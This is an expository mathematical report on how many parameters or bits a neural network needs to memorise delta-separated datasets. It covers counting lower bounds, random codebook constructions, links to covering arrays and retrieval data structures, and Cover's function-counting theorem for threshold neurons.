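# How many parameters a model needs to memorise a separated dataset: lower bounds from counting

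## What it means to memorise a separated dataset

In the theory of neural networks, a model memorises a set of data points if, for every way of labelling the points, some setting of its parameters reproduces the labels. The question is how large a model must be to do this for n points, and *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026) traces work on it back to the 1960s. The model needs enough parameters to store the information in the labels. It may also need to be larger because of how the points are arranged in space, even when the labels contain no more information. Both effects can be shown with four points in the plane.

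### Four points and sixteen labelings

The points A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, 0) and D = (0, −1) are the corners of a square on the unit circle. A labeling (called a "dichotomy" in older papers) assigns 0 or 1 to each point. Four points have 2 · 2 · 2 · 2 = 16 labelings, and n points have 2^n. A bit is a binary digit, so a labeling of the square can be written as four bits. For example, 1010 assigns 1 to A and C and 0 to B and D.

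The smallest network is a single neuron. It multiplies each coordinate of its input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and one more number called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A threshold neuron outputs 1 if the sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Larger networks arrange neurons in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its input. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Vershynin (2020), in *Memory capacity of neural networks with threshold and ReLU activations*, treats the number of parameters as roughly the number of connections between neurons, because there are far fewer biases than weights.

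In the plane, a threshold neuron has three parameters, w1, w2 and b, and splits the plane along the line w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b = 0. This line can leave all four corners of the square on one side, cut off any single corner, or cut off two neighbouring corners. Either side can be labeled 1, so the neuron can produce 14 labelings. It cannot produce the other two, 1010 and 0101. Because C = −A and D = −B, the neuron's sums at A and C add up to 2b, and so do its sums at B and D. The labeling 1010 would require 2b to be at least zero because of A and C, and below zero because of B and D. The labeling 0101 fails for the same reason, with the two pairs swapped.

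So one neuron does not memorise the square, but a network of two hidden neurons and an output neuron does. For 1010, one hidden neuron outputs 1 only at A, the other outputs 1 only at C, and the output neuron outputs 1 if either of them does. Reversing the output neuron gives 0101. For each of the other 14 labelings, one hidden neuron can produce the labeling and the output neuron can copy it. The network has nine parameters, whose values change with the labeling while the architecture stays fixed. Rajput, Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2021) define memorisation for networks in this way in *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks*. Their definition puts no condition on the network's output at any other input, and they set aside its performance on new data.

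If the four points lie on a line instead, at (−1, 0), (−1/3, 0), (1/3, 0) and (1, 0), there are still 16 labelings of four bits each. But a single threshold neuron changes its output at most once along a line, so it realises only 8 of them. The labels 0, 1, 0, 1 change three times from left to right. Each change needs its own first-layer neuron, because later layers cannot give two points different labels if every first-layer neuron has the same output for both. The line therefore needs three first-layer neurons, where the square needed two. The extra neuron is due to the geometry, since the amount of information in the labels has not changed.

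### How far apart the points lie

The main geometric condition in this literature is separation. A dataset in d-dimensional space is delta-separated if all its points lie in the unit ball (within distance 1 of the origin) and every two of them are at least delta apart. The square is delta-separated for delta up to √2, about 1.41, and the four points on the line are delta-separated for delta up to 2/3.

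Rajput and colleagues also accept a version with angles, in which the directions of any two points from the origin differ by at least delta radians. For points on the unit sphere, the choice of version hardly matters. Two unit vectors at angle t are 2 sin(t/2) apart, which is between 2t/π and t, so converting one condition into the other changes delta by at most a factor of π/2. Inside the ball, points can satisfy one condition but not the other. The points (0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0) are 0.8 apart but lie in the same direction, while (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are at a right angle but only about 0.014 apart. Below, delta is a distance unless the text mentions angles.

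Any finite set of distinct points is delta-separated for some delta, so the condition restricts the data only because delta is fixed in advance, for all datasets of a given size or for all sizes. Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters*, make this point about their own variant, which bounds the ratio of the largest distance in the dataset to the smallest. They also show that digital data satisfy it easily. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so two different images cannot be arbitrarily close. For ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, the ratio stays below 2^17. When these images are scaled into the unit ball, distinct ones are at least 1/131,072 apart.

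Only finitely many delta-separated points fit into the ball, and comparing volumes shows how many. Draw a ball of radius delta/2 around each of the n points. The centres are at least delta apart, so these balls touch at most, and all of them lie inside a ball of radius 1 + delta/2 around the origin. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, hence

n · (delta/2)^d ≤ (1 + delta/2)^d, and therefore n ≤ (1 + 2/delta)^d.

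On a line (d = 1), the limit is exact up to rounding. In the plane with delta = √2, it is 5.8, which allows at most five points, although only four fit. In 100 dimensions with delta = 1/2, it is 5^100, or around 10^70, far larger than any real dataset.

The packing number of the ball at distance delta is the largest number of points that fit. The covering number is the smallest number of balls of radius delta that cover the ball. If a packing has no room for another point, every point of the ball lies within delta of some point in the packing. Balls of radius delta around the packing's points therefore cover the ball, so the covering number is at most the packing number. Conversely, a ball of radius delta cannot contain two points more than 2·delta apart, so a packing at any distance above 2·delta has no more points than the covering has balls. Comparing volumes again shows that a covering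 needs at least (1/delta)^d balls. The packing number thus lies between (1/delta)^d and (1 + 2/delta)^d.

### Separation is not general position

Older results on threshold neurons use a different condition, called general position, which requires that no d of the points are linearly dependent. In the plane, this means that no two points lie on one line through the origin. The information theorist Cover stated the condition using flats, which generalise lines and planes to higher dimensions: no k-dimensional flat through the origin, with k below d, contains k + 1 of the points. This condition suits neurons without a bias, because their boundaries all pass through the origin. For neurons with a bias, the corresponding condition is that no d + 1 points lie on one hyperplane (a flat of dimension d − 1, which is a line in the plane), whether or not it passes through the origin. The square fails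 the first condition because the opposite corners A and C lie on a line through the origin, but it meets the second because no three corners lie on one line.

The four evenly spaced points on the horizontal axis are well separated but violate both versions of general position. A square with sides of one millionth and its lower left corner at (0.5, 0.2) is the opposite case. Its corners nearly coincide, but they are in general position because no two are in line with the origin and no three are in line with each other. A single threshold neuron can realise 14 of their 16 labelings, as with the large square, because different weights and a different bias make up for the shift and the shrinking. However, the small square requires more precision. To tell the left corners from the right ones, a neuron with weight 1 on the horizontal coordinate needs a bias accurate to about a millionth, or some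 20 binary digits.

Neither general position nor separation implies the other, and Rajput and colleagues point out that the constructions based on them have opposite weaknesses. One that relies on general position needs no more weights as the points get closer together, but it fails if they all lie on a low-dimensional flat. Vershynin's construction, which relies on separation, still works when the points lie on such a flat, but it needs more weights as delta shrinks.

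### One set of points or every set

A model family may realise every labeling of one arrangement of n points but not of another. For example, the single neuron realises all eight labelings of A, B and C, but if three points lie on a line, it cannot label the outer two 1 and the middle one 0.

The best-known measure of capacity, the VC dimension, requires a family to realise every labeling of only one set of n points, even if it fails on other sets of that size. Sutherland (2025), in the lecture notes *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, starts from the growth function, the largest number of labelings of n points that a family can realise when the points are placed as favourably as possible. For one threshold neuron in the plane, its values are 2, 4, 8 and 14 for one to four points. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest n for which the growth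 function equals 2^n, so it is three for this neuron. The notes give a similar example with discs, which can pick out any subset of the corners of an equilateral triangle but cannot pick out the two ends of a row of three points without the middle one.

Memorising delta-separated data is a stricter requirement than having a VC dimension of at least n. A family has VC dimension at least n if it can realise every labeling of some set of n points. To memorise delta-separated data, it must realise every labeling of *every* delta-separated set of n points. The single neuron shows how delta matters. If delta is at most 1, three delta-separated points can lie on a line within the unit disc, and the neuron can memorise two points but not three. If delta is above 1, three such points on a line would span more than the disc's diameter, so every delta-separated triple is a proper triangle (these exist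 up to delta = √3), and the neuron can memorise all of them. The neuron's VC dimension is three for every delta.

A family that memorises every delta-separated set of n points has a VC dimension of at least n, provided that n is at most the packing number, so that such a set exists. An upper bound on VC dimension therefore rules out small models, and Vershynin notes that it also caps memory capacity. But a VC dimension of at least n does not imply that the family memorises every such set. For threshold networks, Park and colleagues report that on the order of n/log n parameters are necessary and sufficient to shatter at least one set of n points, meaning to realise all its labelings. By contrast, Sontag's *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k-1)/2 Parameters* (1997) proves that certain classes of analytic functions need at least (n − 1)/2 parameters to shatter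 every set of n points in general position. The sets that a smaller model cannot shatter fill open regions, so moving the points slightly does not help.

Sontag's theorem sets no minimum distance between the points of a bad set, so requiring a fixed separation delta may exclude such sets. Park and colleagues introduced their separation condition for this reason. Lower bounds for separated data must consider only separated sets. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) does this for networks that must fit every labeled collection of n separated points.

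### Lower bounds and constructions

A lower bound shows that every network below a certain size fails on some labeling of some delta-separated set, so one bad set is enough to prove it. A construction shows that a certain size suffices, so it has to work for all delta-separated sets and all labelings. For four points, threshold neurons and delta up to 2/3, the points on the line give a lower bound of three neurons in the first layer. An older result shows that one hidden layer of n − 1 threshold neurons can realise any labeling of any n points, so the minimum is exactly three.

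For large n, a lower bound and a construction usually count as matching if they agree up to a constant factor. O(n) means at most a constant times n, Ω(n) means at least a constant times n, and Θ(n) means both. A tilde over the letter means that logarithmic factors are also ignored. If the bound and the construction do not match, the minimum lies between them, and closing the gap requires a smaller network or a better proof. A construction proves that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them.

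### Where the question came from

Baum (1988), in *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons*, looked for the smallest threshold network that can produce any labeling of n points in d dimensions. He found that one hidden layer of n/d neurons, rounded up, is enough for points in general position. He then suggested that two hidden layers with about √n neurons might be enough, still with about n weights, if the points were restricted in a way that removed the geometric obstacles. This is consistent with the number of connections between two layers of √n neurons, which is n. One restriction he proposed was to binary vectors, which are automatically separated, since any two distinct ones are at least 1/√d apart after scaling into the unit ball. Vershynin's 2020 theorem, which he describes as almost a positive answer to Baum's question, assumes separated points on the unit sphere.

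In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary image networks on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. An Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on test images, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, with random labels from 1,000 classes, training accuracy was 95.20% without retuning. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that this was puzzling because random labels should have produced a high training error if such networks were effectively simple models.

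Fitting one random labeling of one dataset is weaker than memorisation in the strict sense, though it shows that training can find the parameters. Zhang and colleagues also proved a strict result: a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labeling of any n distinct points in d dimensions. For four points in the plane, that is ten parameters. The networks they trained were much larger than the information in the labels required. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes carry about 166,000 bits, while 1.65 million parameters at 32 bits each take up about 53 million. The networks began to fit the labels sooner when the team replaced the photographs with random pixels. The team suggested that this may be because the noise images lay farther apart than photographs of the same class.

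## The number of bits any model needs

The weights of a trained network, written in binary, form a string of bits. The architecture is a fixed procedure that takes this string and a point and returns a label. A compressed file and its decoder work the same way, so a bound on the string's length applies to both. Each string defines one model, a function that labels every point of the region S from which the data come. Rajput and colleagues asked how long the strings must be for the models together to memorise every delta-separated set of n points in S. Their two lower bounds and a random construction determine the answer up to a constant factor, and a small change to the proof narrows the gap between the upper and lower bounds to a few bits more than log2 n.

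Below, M is the number of models and P is the packing number of S at distance delta. We assume P is at least n.

### Counting labelings and comparing columns

Any n points of S that are at least delta apart have 2^n labelings, and each model produces exactly one of them, so M is at least 2^n. Only 2^n − 1 strings are shorter than n bits (counting the empty one), so at least one model has a description of n bits or more, whatever the values of delta and d.

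The second bound does depend on the geometry. Draw up a table with one row for each model and one column for each point of a largest packing, and enter the label that the model gives the point. Suppose that two columns are equal. Then no model gives these two points different labels, and the family fails on any dataset that contains both of them with opposite labels. All P columns must therefore differ. A column of M zeros and ones can take only 2^M forms, so P ≤ 2^M. Hence M is at least log2 P, and a model's description needs at least log2 log2 P bits. Rajput and colleagues combine the two results into a lower bound of

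max(n, log2 log2 P) bits.

The column argument uses only two of the n points, but it shows that a finite number of bits can suffice only if the points are separated by some minimum distance. If the points may lie arbitrarily close together, P is infinite, and no finite set of models can memorise every labelled pair of points. The ReLU network of Zhang and colleagues can fit any distinct points, however close, because its parameters are real numbers with unlimited digits.

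The four corners of the square, √2 apart, make a small test case. Suppose the models only have to memorise any two of the corners, so that n = 2. Counting labelings shows that at least four models are necessary, and comparing columns shows only that at least two are. The true minimum for these corners is five:

| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
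| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any two columns of this table contain all four patterns 11, 10, 01 and 00. With only four models, each pair of columns would need to contain each pattern exactly once, and at most three columns of length four can do that. The geometry therefore raises the requirement from log2 4 = 2 bits to log2 5, about 2.3 bits.

### A random table that is large enough

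Rajput and colleagues prove the upper bound by covering S with balls of radius just under delta/2 and assigning each point of S to one ball that contains it. This divides S into R regions, where R is the covering number at that radius. Two points of a delta-separated dataset never share a region, so it is enough to consider models that give all points of a region the same label. There are 2^R such models, far more than necessary, so Rajput and colleagues pick M of them at random, tossing a fair coin to label each region in each model.

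Now choose n regions and a labeling of them. A random model produces this labeling with probability 2^(−n), and all M models miss it with probability

(1 − 2^(−n))^M < e^(−M/2^n).

There are at most (2R)^n ways to choose the regions and their labels. The probability that at least one of these choices goes wrong is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, so it is below (2R)^n · e^(−M/2^n). This is at most 1 once M reaches 2^n · n · ln(2R). Some table of that size therefore has no gaps, and the row number of a model in this table takes

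n + log2 n + log2 ln(2R) bits, rounded up.

On the unit sphere, log P and log R both grow like d · log(1/delta). The minimum number of bits is therefore on the order of n + log d + log log(1/delta), where n comes from the labels and the other terms come from the geometry.

### The two requirements add up

A memoriser has to meet the two requirements with separate bits, up to two bits. The maximum of the two terms doesn't show this, but a further counting argument does. Fix n − 2 points of the packing and group the models by the labels they give these points. There are 2^(n−2) possible patterns, so the rarest one occurs in at most M/2^(n−2) models. Keep only those models and compare their columns for the other P − n + 2 points.

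These columns must all differ. If two were equal, one could give the n − 2 fixed points the rarest pattern and the two other points opposite labels, and no model would fit. The column argument now applies to a table with at most M/2^(n−2) rows:

P − n + 2 ≤ 2^(M/2^(n−2)), and therefore log2 M ≥ n − 2 + log2 log2(P − n + 2).

This bound is stronger than the plain bound of n bits once the packing has more than n + 14 points. When log2 log2 P is as large as n, it gives about 2n − 2 bits, while the maximum gives n.

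### The same table in combinatorics

Combinatorialists studied such tables decades earlier. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) defines a binary covering array of strength t as a table of zeros and ones in which any t columns contain all 2^t patterns. The table of models must meet this condition with t = n. *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (Choi, Kim and Oh, 2011) lists circuit testing among the uses of these arrays. Each row is a test and each column is a switch, so the tests cover every combination of settings for any t switches.

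The object is also called a "universal set" or a "k-independent family". The second name comes from a 1973 paper by Kleitman and Spencer, whose main theorem appears in full in *Coloring Chains for Compression with Uncertain Priors* (Golowich, 2017). Kleitman and Spencer call k subsets of a set independent if all 2^k parts of their Venn diagram contain an element. A larger family is k-independent if every k of its members are independent. Here the elements are the models, and each packing point stands for the set of models that label it 1. An empty part of the Venn diagram then corresponds to a labeling that no model produces.

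Kleitman and Spencer asked how many subsets such a family can have. *Shattering k-sets with Permutations* (2021) restates their theorem as a bound on the number of rows for a given number of columns. In this report's notation, for fixed n and sufficiently large P, the smallest possible M lies between a constant times 2^n · log P and a constant times n · 2^n · log P. The logarithms of these two bounds differ by about log2 n bits. The bounds derived above have a similar gap, but they hold for every P and have explicit constants. The step with the rarest pattern also has a precedent in an inequality by Roux, cited by Choi and colleagues, which states that a binary array with one more column and one more unit of strength needs at least twice as many rows. Applying it n − 2 times reduces the problem to pairs of columns.

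The exact answer for pairs, known since 1973, is that m rows allow at most (m − 1 choose ⌊m/2⌋ − 1) columns. This gives three columns for m = 4 and four for m = 5, as for the corners of the square. Using this exact count in place of the logarithm improves the bound slightly for all n, but recent work still uses the logarithmic form. *An improved Lower Bound for Local Failover in Directed Networks* (2026) cites 2^(t−2) · log(l − t + 1) rows for l columns, up to lower-order terms, which agrees with the bound above for t = n and l = P.

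### A thousand points on a sphere

For points on the unit sphere in d dimensions that are at least delta apart, Rajput and colleagues prove that the packing number is at least (1/(4·delta))^(d−1). With d = 10 and delta = 0.01, this bound is 25^9, or about 3.8 · 10^12. Its binary logarithm is 41.8, and the binary logarithm of 41.8 is 5.4. A memoriser for n = 1000 such points therefore needs at least 998 + 5.4 = 1003.4 bits. The exact count for pairs raises this to 1003.5 bits.

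For the construction, the volume bound from the previous section limits R to (1 + 4/delta)^d = 401^10, or about 10^26. Rajput and colleagues state a smaller bound, (2/delta)^d for a packing at distance delta, but their proof uses balls of radius delta around points that may be only delta apart, and such balls can overlap. The correction hardly changes the number of bits, because R enters only through two logarithms. With R = 401^10, ln(2R) is 60.6, and its binary logarithm is 5.9. Adding 1000 and log2 1000, which is 10.0, gives 1015.9, so 1016 bits suffice.

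The labels account for 1000 of these bits and the geometry for at most 16. Making the points much closer barely changes the total:

| delta | Bits necessary | Bits sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1003.4 | 1015.9 |
| 10^(−100) | 1009.5 | 1021.1 |
| 10^(−10,000) | 1016.2 | 1027.8 |

For the separation to matter as much as the labels, log2 log2 P would have to reach n, so P would have to reach 2^(2^n). Since P is at most (3/delta)^d for delta up to 1, this requires

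delta ≤ 3 · 2^(−2^n/d),

which is doubly exponentially small in n. In the example, delta would have about 3 · 10^299 zeros after the decimal point. Even for ten points in ten dimensions, it would have to be below 5 · 10^(−31).

Digital data are far from this regime. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates. For a million such images with two labels and the separation of ImageNet, the same formula gives a million bits plus 41. If a network needs many more bits than this, the cause must be its architecture or how it encodes its weights.

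### Storing labels without storing points

Storing the dataset itself would take about 33,000 bits (log2(25^9 choose 1000)) just to specify which 1000 of the 25^9 packing points it contains, before storing any labels. The memoriser uses only 1016 bits because it may return anything on points outside the dataset.

Counting the datasets that one model fits explains the saving. A model labels all R regions, so for every choice of n regions it is right about exactly one labeling. If we record only which regions the points lie in, there are (R choose n) · 2^n labeled datasets, and each model fits (R choose n) of them. Dividing the first count by the second shows that fitting every dataset takes at least 2^n models. The extra 16 bits in the random construction allow for overlap, since several models may fit one dataset while other datasets still have none. The dataset can't be recovered from the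 string, because a single string fits (R choose n) datasets.

Computer scientists call this task static retrieval. A data structure stores a v-bit value for each of n keys and has to return the correct value only for those keys. *Static Retrieval Revisited* (Hu, Kuszmaul and colleagues, 2025) gives nv bits as the information-theoretic minimum. It contrasts retrieval with a dictionary, which also has to detect whether a key belongs to the set.

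That detection takes a lot of memory. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, calculated how much is needed for n keys that make up a vanishing fraction of all possible keys. Their tester gives each possible key a confidence score between 0 and 1. The memory needed per key is the smallest achievable Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the scores of stored keys and those of all others. If the tester always accepts stored keys and wrongly accepts others at rate ε, this is log2(1/ε) bits per key. At an error rate of 1%, recognising the thousand points on the sphere would take about 6,600 bits, over six times as many as storing their labels. Each halving of the error rate adds another thousand bits.

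Guo and Li apply this result to language models, treating unstructured facts such as phone numbers as the keys. When memory is limited and training penalises errors by the logarithm of the assigned probability, the best strategy is to give the same high confidence to all true facts and some false ones. They observed this tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in pretrained language models fine-tuned on synthetic identifiers and real book numbers.

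The count of n bits also assumes that the labels stay fixed. A stored string needs more bits if someone must be able to change one point's label later using the string but without access to the other points. For labels of b bits, Hu, Kuszmaul and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds for Value-Dynamic Retrieval* that such a string needs nb + n · log2 e bits, up to lower-order terms, if b grows with n and the possible keys far outnumber the stored ones. That is about 1.44 extra bits per point. For one-bit labels, they cite an earlier lower bound of 0.16 extra bits per point. Allowing edits therefore adds a number of bits proportional to n, whereas the separation of the points adds only a double logarithm.

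### More classes and tolerated errors

With C classes in place of two, n points have C^n labelings, and a memoriser needs at least n · log2 C bits. The column argument carries over, with C^M possible columns in place of 2^M. In the random construction, a model now hits a given labeling with probability C^(−n), and the same steps show that

n · log2 C + log2 n + log2 ln(C·R) bits, rounded up,

suffice. *Universal Sets and Cover-Free Families* (2016) states essentially the same bound for tables with any number of symbols. For the points on the sphere and ten classes, at least 3,322 bits are necessary and 3,338 suffice.

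Tolerating errors reduces the main term. Suppose a model may get a fraction ε of the n labels wrong, with ε below 1/2. It then serves for every labeling that differs from its own in at most εn places. There are at most 2^(H(ε)·n) of these, where

H(ε) = −ε · log2 ε − (1 − ε) · log2(1 − ε)

is the binary entropy. Covering all 2^n labelings therefore takes at least 2^((1 − H(ε))·n) models, or (1 − H(ε)) · n bits. For a thousand points, this is 919 bits at an error rate of 1% and 531 bits at 10%.

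If 1% of the labels may be wrong, counting the labelings within ten errors exactly improves the lower bound to 922 bits, and the random construction needs 939. Allowing ten errors therefore saves about 78 bits, which is also the number needed to record which ten of the thousand labels are wrong. If half the labels may be wrong, one bit is enough, because one of the two constant models always agrees with at least half of them.

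The geometric term remains as long as ε is below 1/2 (assuming n is even, for simplicity). If P is greater than (n − 1) · 2^M, at least n points of the packing have the same column. If half of these n points are labelled 0 and half 1, each model gives all n the same label and so gets half of them wrong. M must therefore be at least log2(P/(n − 1)), and the description still needs roughly log2 log2 P bits.

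### From a codebook to a usable memoriser

The lower bounds hold for every model with a finite description. A random codebook nearly meets them, but in the example it has up to 2^1016 rows, far too many to store. Fitting a labeling would mean searching for a matching row, which takes about 2^1000 attempts on average. The decoder could in principle be a short program that rebuilds the codebook by trying tables in a fixed order until one works, but it would never finish in practice.

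Removing the randomness does not solve this problem. *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (2021) describes an explicit construction from 1995 by Naor, Schulman and Srinivasan, which translates to n + O((log n)^2) + log log R bits. But any such table has at least 2^n rows. *Universal Sets and Cover-Free Families* uses "polynomial time" for tables of this kind to mean polynomial in the number of patterns, which is 2^n here.

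Retrieval structures avoid the codebook. They first need a key for each point, which rounding provides. If the cube that contains the sphere is divided into small cubes of side delta/√d, two points in the same small cube are less than delta apart, so each small cube contains at most one data point. In the example there are 633^10 small cubes, about 2^93, and finding a point's cube only requires rounding its ten coordinates.

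In their 2026 paper, Hu and colleagues then store the labels using linear algebra on bits, where 1 + 1 = 0. A function h assigns each key a vector of n bits. If the vectors of the n data points are linearly independent, n linear equations can be solved for an n-bit vector z whose product with each data point's vector is that point's label. A random h makes the vectors independent with probability at least 1/4, so a fixed list of fewer than 2^18 functions contains a suitable one for each possible dataset in the example. The string consists of an 18-bit position in this list and the 1000 bits of z, a total of 1018 bits, which is two more than for the codebook. Solving the equations replaces the search for a row, and multiplying two bit vectors gives a label.

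The functions in that list are still huge random tables, shown to exist by a probability argument. Practical structures replace them with hash functions, which scramble a key with a short computation, and can be both fast and close to the minimum size. The 2025 paper by Hu and colleagues describes a structure due to Dietzfelbinger and Walzer that returns one-bit labels in constant time and stores only O(log n) bits beyond the labels. This assumes random hash functions whose resource use is not counted. When the number of keys is polynomial in n, Hu and colleagues can drop this assumption by storing about n^(2/3) more bits, up to logarithmic factors.

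If each label is about as long as a machine word, of order log n bits, answering in constant time requires extra space proportional to n. With two classes this trade-off between speed and memory does not arise, and the codebook's inefficiency is specific to one proof.

A neural network is more constrained than a data structure, because it has to compute the rounding, hashing and product with layers of simple neurons. The threshold network of Rajput and colleagues still needs only O(n · log² n · log log n) bits after its first layer, which is within logarithmic factors of the minimum.

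Counting bits does not limit the number of parameters if they can be arbitrary real numbers, because a single real number can encode any number of bits. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) uses rational parameters to approximate a whole class of functions to any accuracy with a fixed number of neurons, but an integer among the parameters grows as the accuracy improves. This growth is unavoidable because specifying any one of N distinct networks with the same architecture takes on the order of log2 N bits in the worst case, however few parameters hold those bits.

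## Cover's theorem: how many labelings one neuron can realise

If any decoder is allowed, a thousand labels fit in little more than a thousand bits. A single threshold neuron is a much more limited decoder because it can only separate points with a hyperplane. Its weights are real numbers, so its limits come from geometry, not from the number of bits it can store. In 1965, Cover worked out exactly how many labelings the neuron can realise when the points are in general position.

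### The count

Take n points in general position in d dimensions and a neuron without a bias, whose boundary is a hyperplane through the origin. The neuron realises a labeling if the points labeled 1 lie strictly on one side of the hyperplane and the points labeled 0 lie strictly on the other. By Cover's function-counting theorem, the number of realisable labelings is

C(n, d) = 2 · [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)].

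Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, credit the result to Schläfli, Winder and Wendel as well as Cover. The first few values are:

| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 | n = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| d = 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| d = 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 22 | 32 |
| d = 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 | 52 |

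The neuron realises all 2^n labelings when n ≤ d, and all but two when n = d + 1. The formula does not depend on the distances between the points, so the square with sides of one millionth has as many realisable labelings as the large one.

### What happens when a point is added

Each entry in the table is the sum of its left neighbour and the entry above that neighbour. For example, 32 = 22 + 10. In symbols,

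C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1),

and the proof of the theorem consists in showing why.

Suppose a hyperplane realises some labeling of n points, and add a new point y. The old labeling extends to at least one labeling of all n + 1 points, since y falls on one side or the other. It extends to two exactly when some hyperplane that realises it passes through y. If such a hyperplane exists, a slight tilt can put y on either side while keeping the old points on their original sides. Conversely, if two weight vectors realise the old labeling but put y on opposite sides, some weighted average of them gives a hyperplane through y. That hyperplane still labels the old points correctly, because a weighted average of two sums with the same sign keeps that sign.

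So C(n+1, d) equals C(n, d) plus the number of old labelings that a hyperplane through y can realise. Such a hyperplane contains the line through the origin and y. Projecting along this line gives a space of dimension d − 1, where the hyperplane becomes a hyperplane through the origin and every old point stays on its side. The projected points are again in general position, because if d − 1 of them were dependent, the corresponding original points and y would be d dependent points. The extra term is therefore C(n, d−1).

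Applying the recursion n − 1 times, down to a single point, gives the formula. At each step the dimension either stays the same or drops by one, so there are (n−1 choose k) ways for it to drop k times. Each way ends at C(1, d−k), which is 2 if at least one dimension is left and 0 otherwise.

The same argument can be made in the space of weights. Each data point x defines a hyperplane through the origin that separates the weight vectors whose inner product with x is positive from those whose inner product with x is negative. Together, the n hyperplanes divide the space into regions, each containing exactly the weight vectors that realise one labeling. For three points in the plane, three lines through the origin cut the weight space into six sectors, matching C(3, 2) = 6. A new point adds a hyperplane, which cuts some of the regions in two.

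### Four points in the plane

A bias is equivalent to one more input dimension, because if every point has an extra coordinate equal to 1, the weight on that coordinate acts as the bias. A neuron with a bias can therefore realise C(n, d+1) labelings of n points in d dimensions, provided that no d + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane. For four points in the plane with no three in line, it can realise C(4, 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labelings.

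The recursion gives 14 labelings for the square with corners A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, 0) and D = (0, −1). Lines realise all eight labelings of A, B and C. Seen from D, B lies between A and C, so no line through D separates B from the other two. Lines through D realise the remaining six labelings, and for these D can take either label, which gives twelve labelings of the square. In the two labelings that separate B from A and C, D must have the same label as A and C, which gives two more, for a total of 14. The two labelings of the square that no line realises, 1010 and 0101, are the exclusive or (XOR) and its negation.

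The theorem determines how many labelings are missing, but not which ones. If D moves inside the triangle ABC, 14 labelings are still realisable, but the missing two are now those in which D has one label and A, B and C have the other.

The theorem also explains the 8 realisable labelings of four points on a line. With the added coordinate, the points span only a plane rather than three-dimensional space. Any two are linearly independent, so they are in general position within that plane, and the count is C(4, 2) = 8. For n points on a line, the count is C(n, 2) = 2n.

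### Half of all labelings at 2d points

The neuron can realise a share C(n, d)/2^n of all labelings, which equals the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most d − 1 heads. For n = 2d there are 2d − 1 tosses, so "at most d − 1 heads" means fewer heads than tails. By symmetry, this probability is exactly 1/2. In this sense a neuron with d weights has a capacity of 2d points, or two per weight.

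For large n, the number of heads is approximately normally distributed. The university notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* give the resulting approximation: the share of labelings the neuron can realise is about the probability that a standard normal variable is below (2d − n)/√n. The transition around n = 2d is therefore about √n points wide, which becomes narrower relative to 2d as the dimension d grows. With 100 weights, the share falls from 93% at 180 points to 9% at 220. With 1,000 weights, the neuron cannot realise about one labeling in a million at 1,800 points, and at 2,200 points it can realise only about one in 100,000.

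Realising most labelings is much easier than realising all of them. One in a million of the 2^1800 labelings is still about 2^1780 labelings, and a model that memorises the points must realise those too. The neuron with 1,000 weights memorises at most 1,000 points, which is also its VC dimension. Between d and 2d points, a neuron in high dimensions can very likely realise a random labeling, even though there is always some labeling it cannot realise. Even for the simplest network, the limit on the number of points is therefore twice as large for random labelings as for every labeling.

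Cover also used the recursion to study prediction. For a fraction C(n, d−1)/C(n, d) of the realisable labelings, the label of a new point remains open, because hyperplanes that fit the old labels can pass on either side of the point. As d grows, this fraction tends to 1 if n is at most 2d, and to d/(n − d) if n is a larger fixed multiple of d, so it is still one half with 3d points. The data therefore begin to constrain the neuron's predictions only when n exceeds about 2d, the most points it can typically fit with random labels.

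### Curved boundaries

The theorem also covers some curved boundaries. A feature map converts each point into D numbers, called features, and the neuron applies its weights to these instead of the original coordinates. In the plane, the six features 1, x1, x2, x1², x1·x2 and x2² make the boundary a conic section, such as an ellipse or a hyperbola. If the feature vectors are in general position, the neuron realises C(n, D) labelings and has a capacity of 2D points.

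With these six features, the neuron realises all 16 labelings of the square. For XOR it can use the combination x1² − x2², which is 1 at A and C and −1 at B and D. In general, n features are enough for every labeling of n points if the feature vectors are linearly independent. But each feature needs its own weight, so the capacity remains two points per weight. (In a network with a hidden layer, the hidden neurons supply the output neuron with features that are themselves adjustable.)

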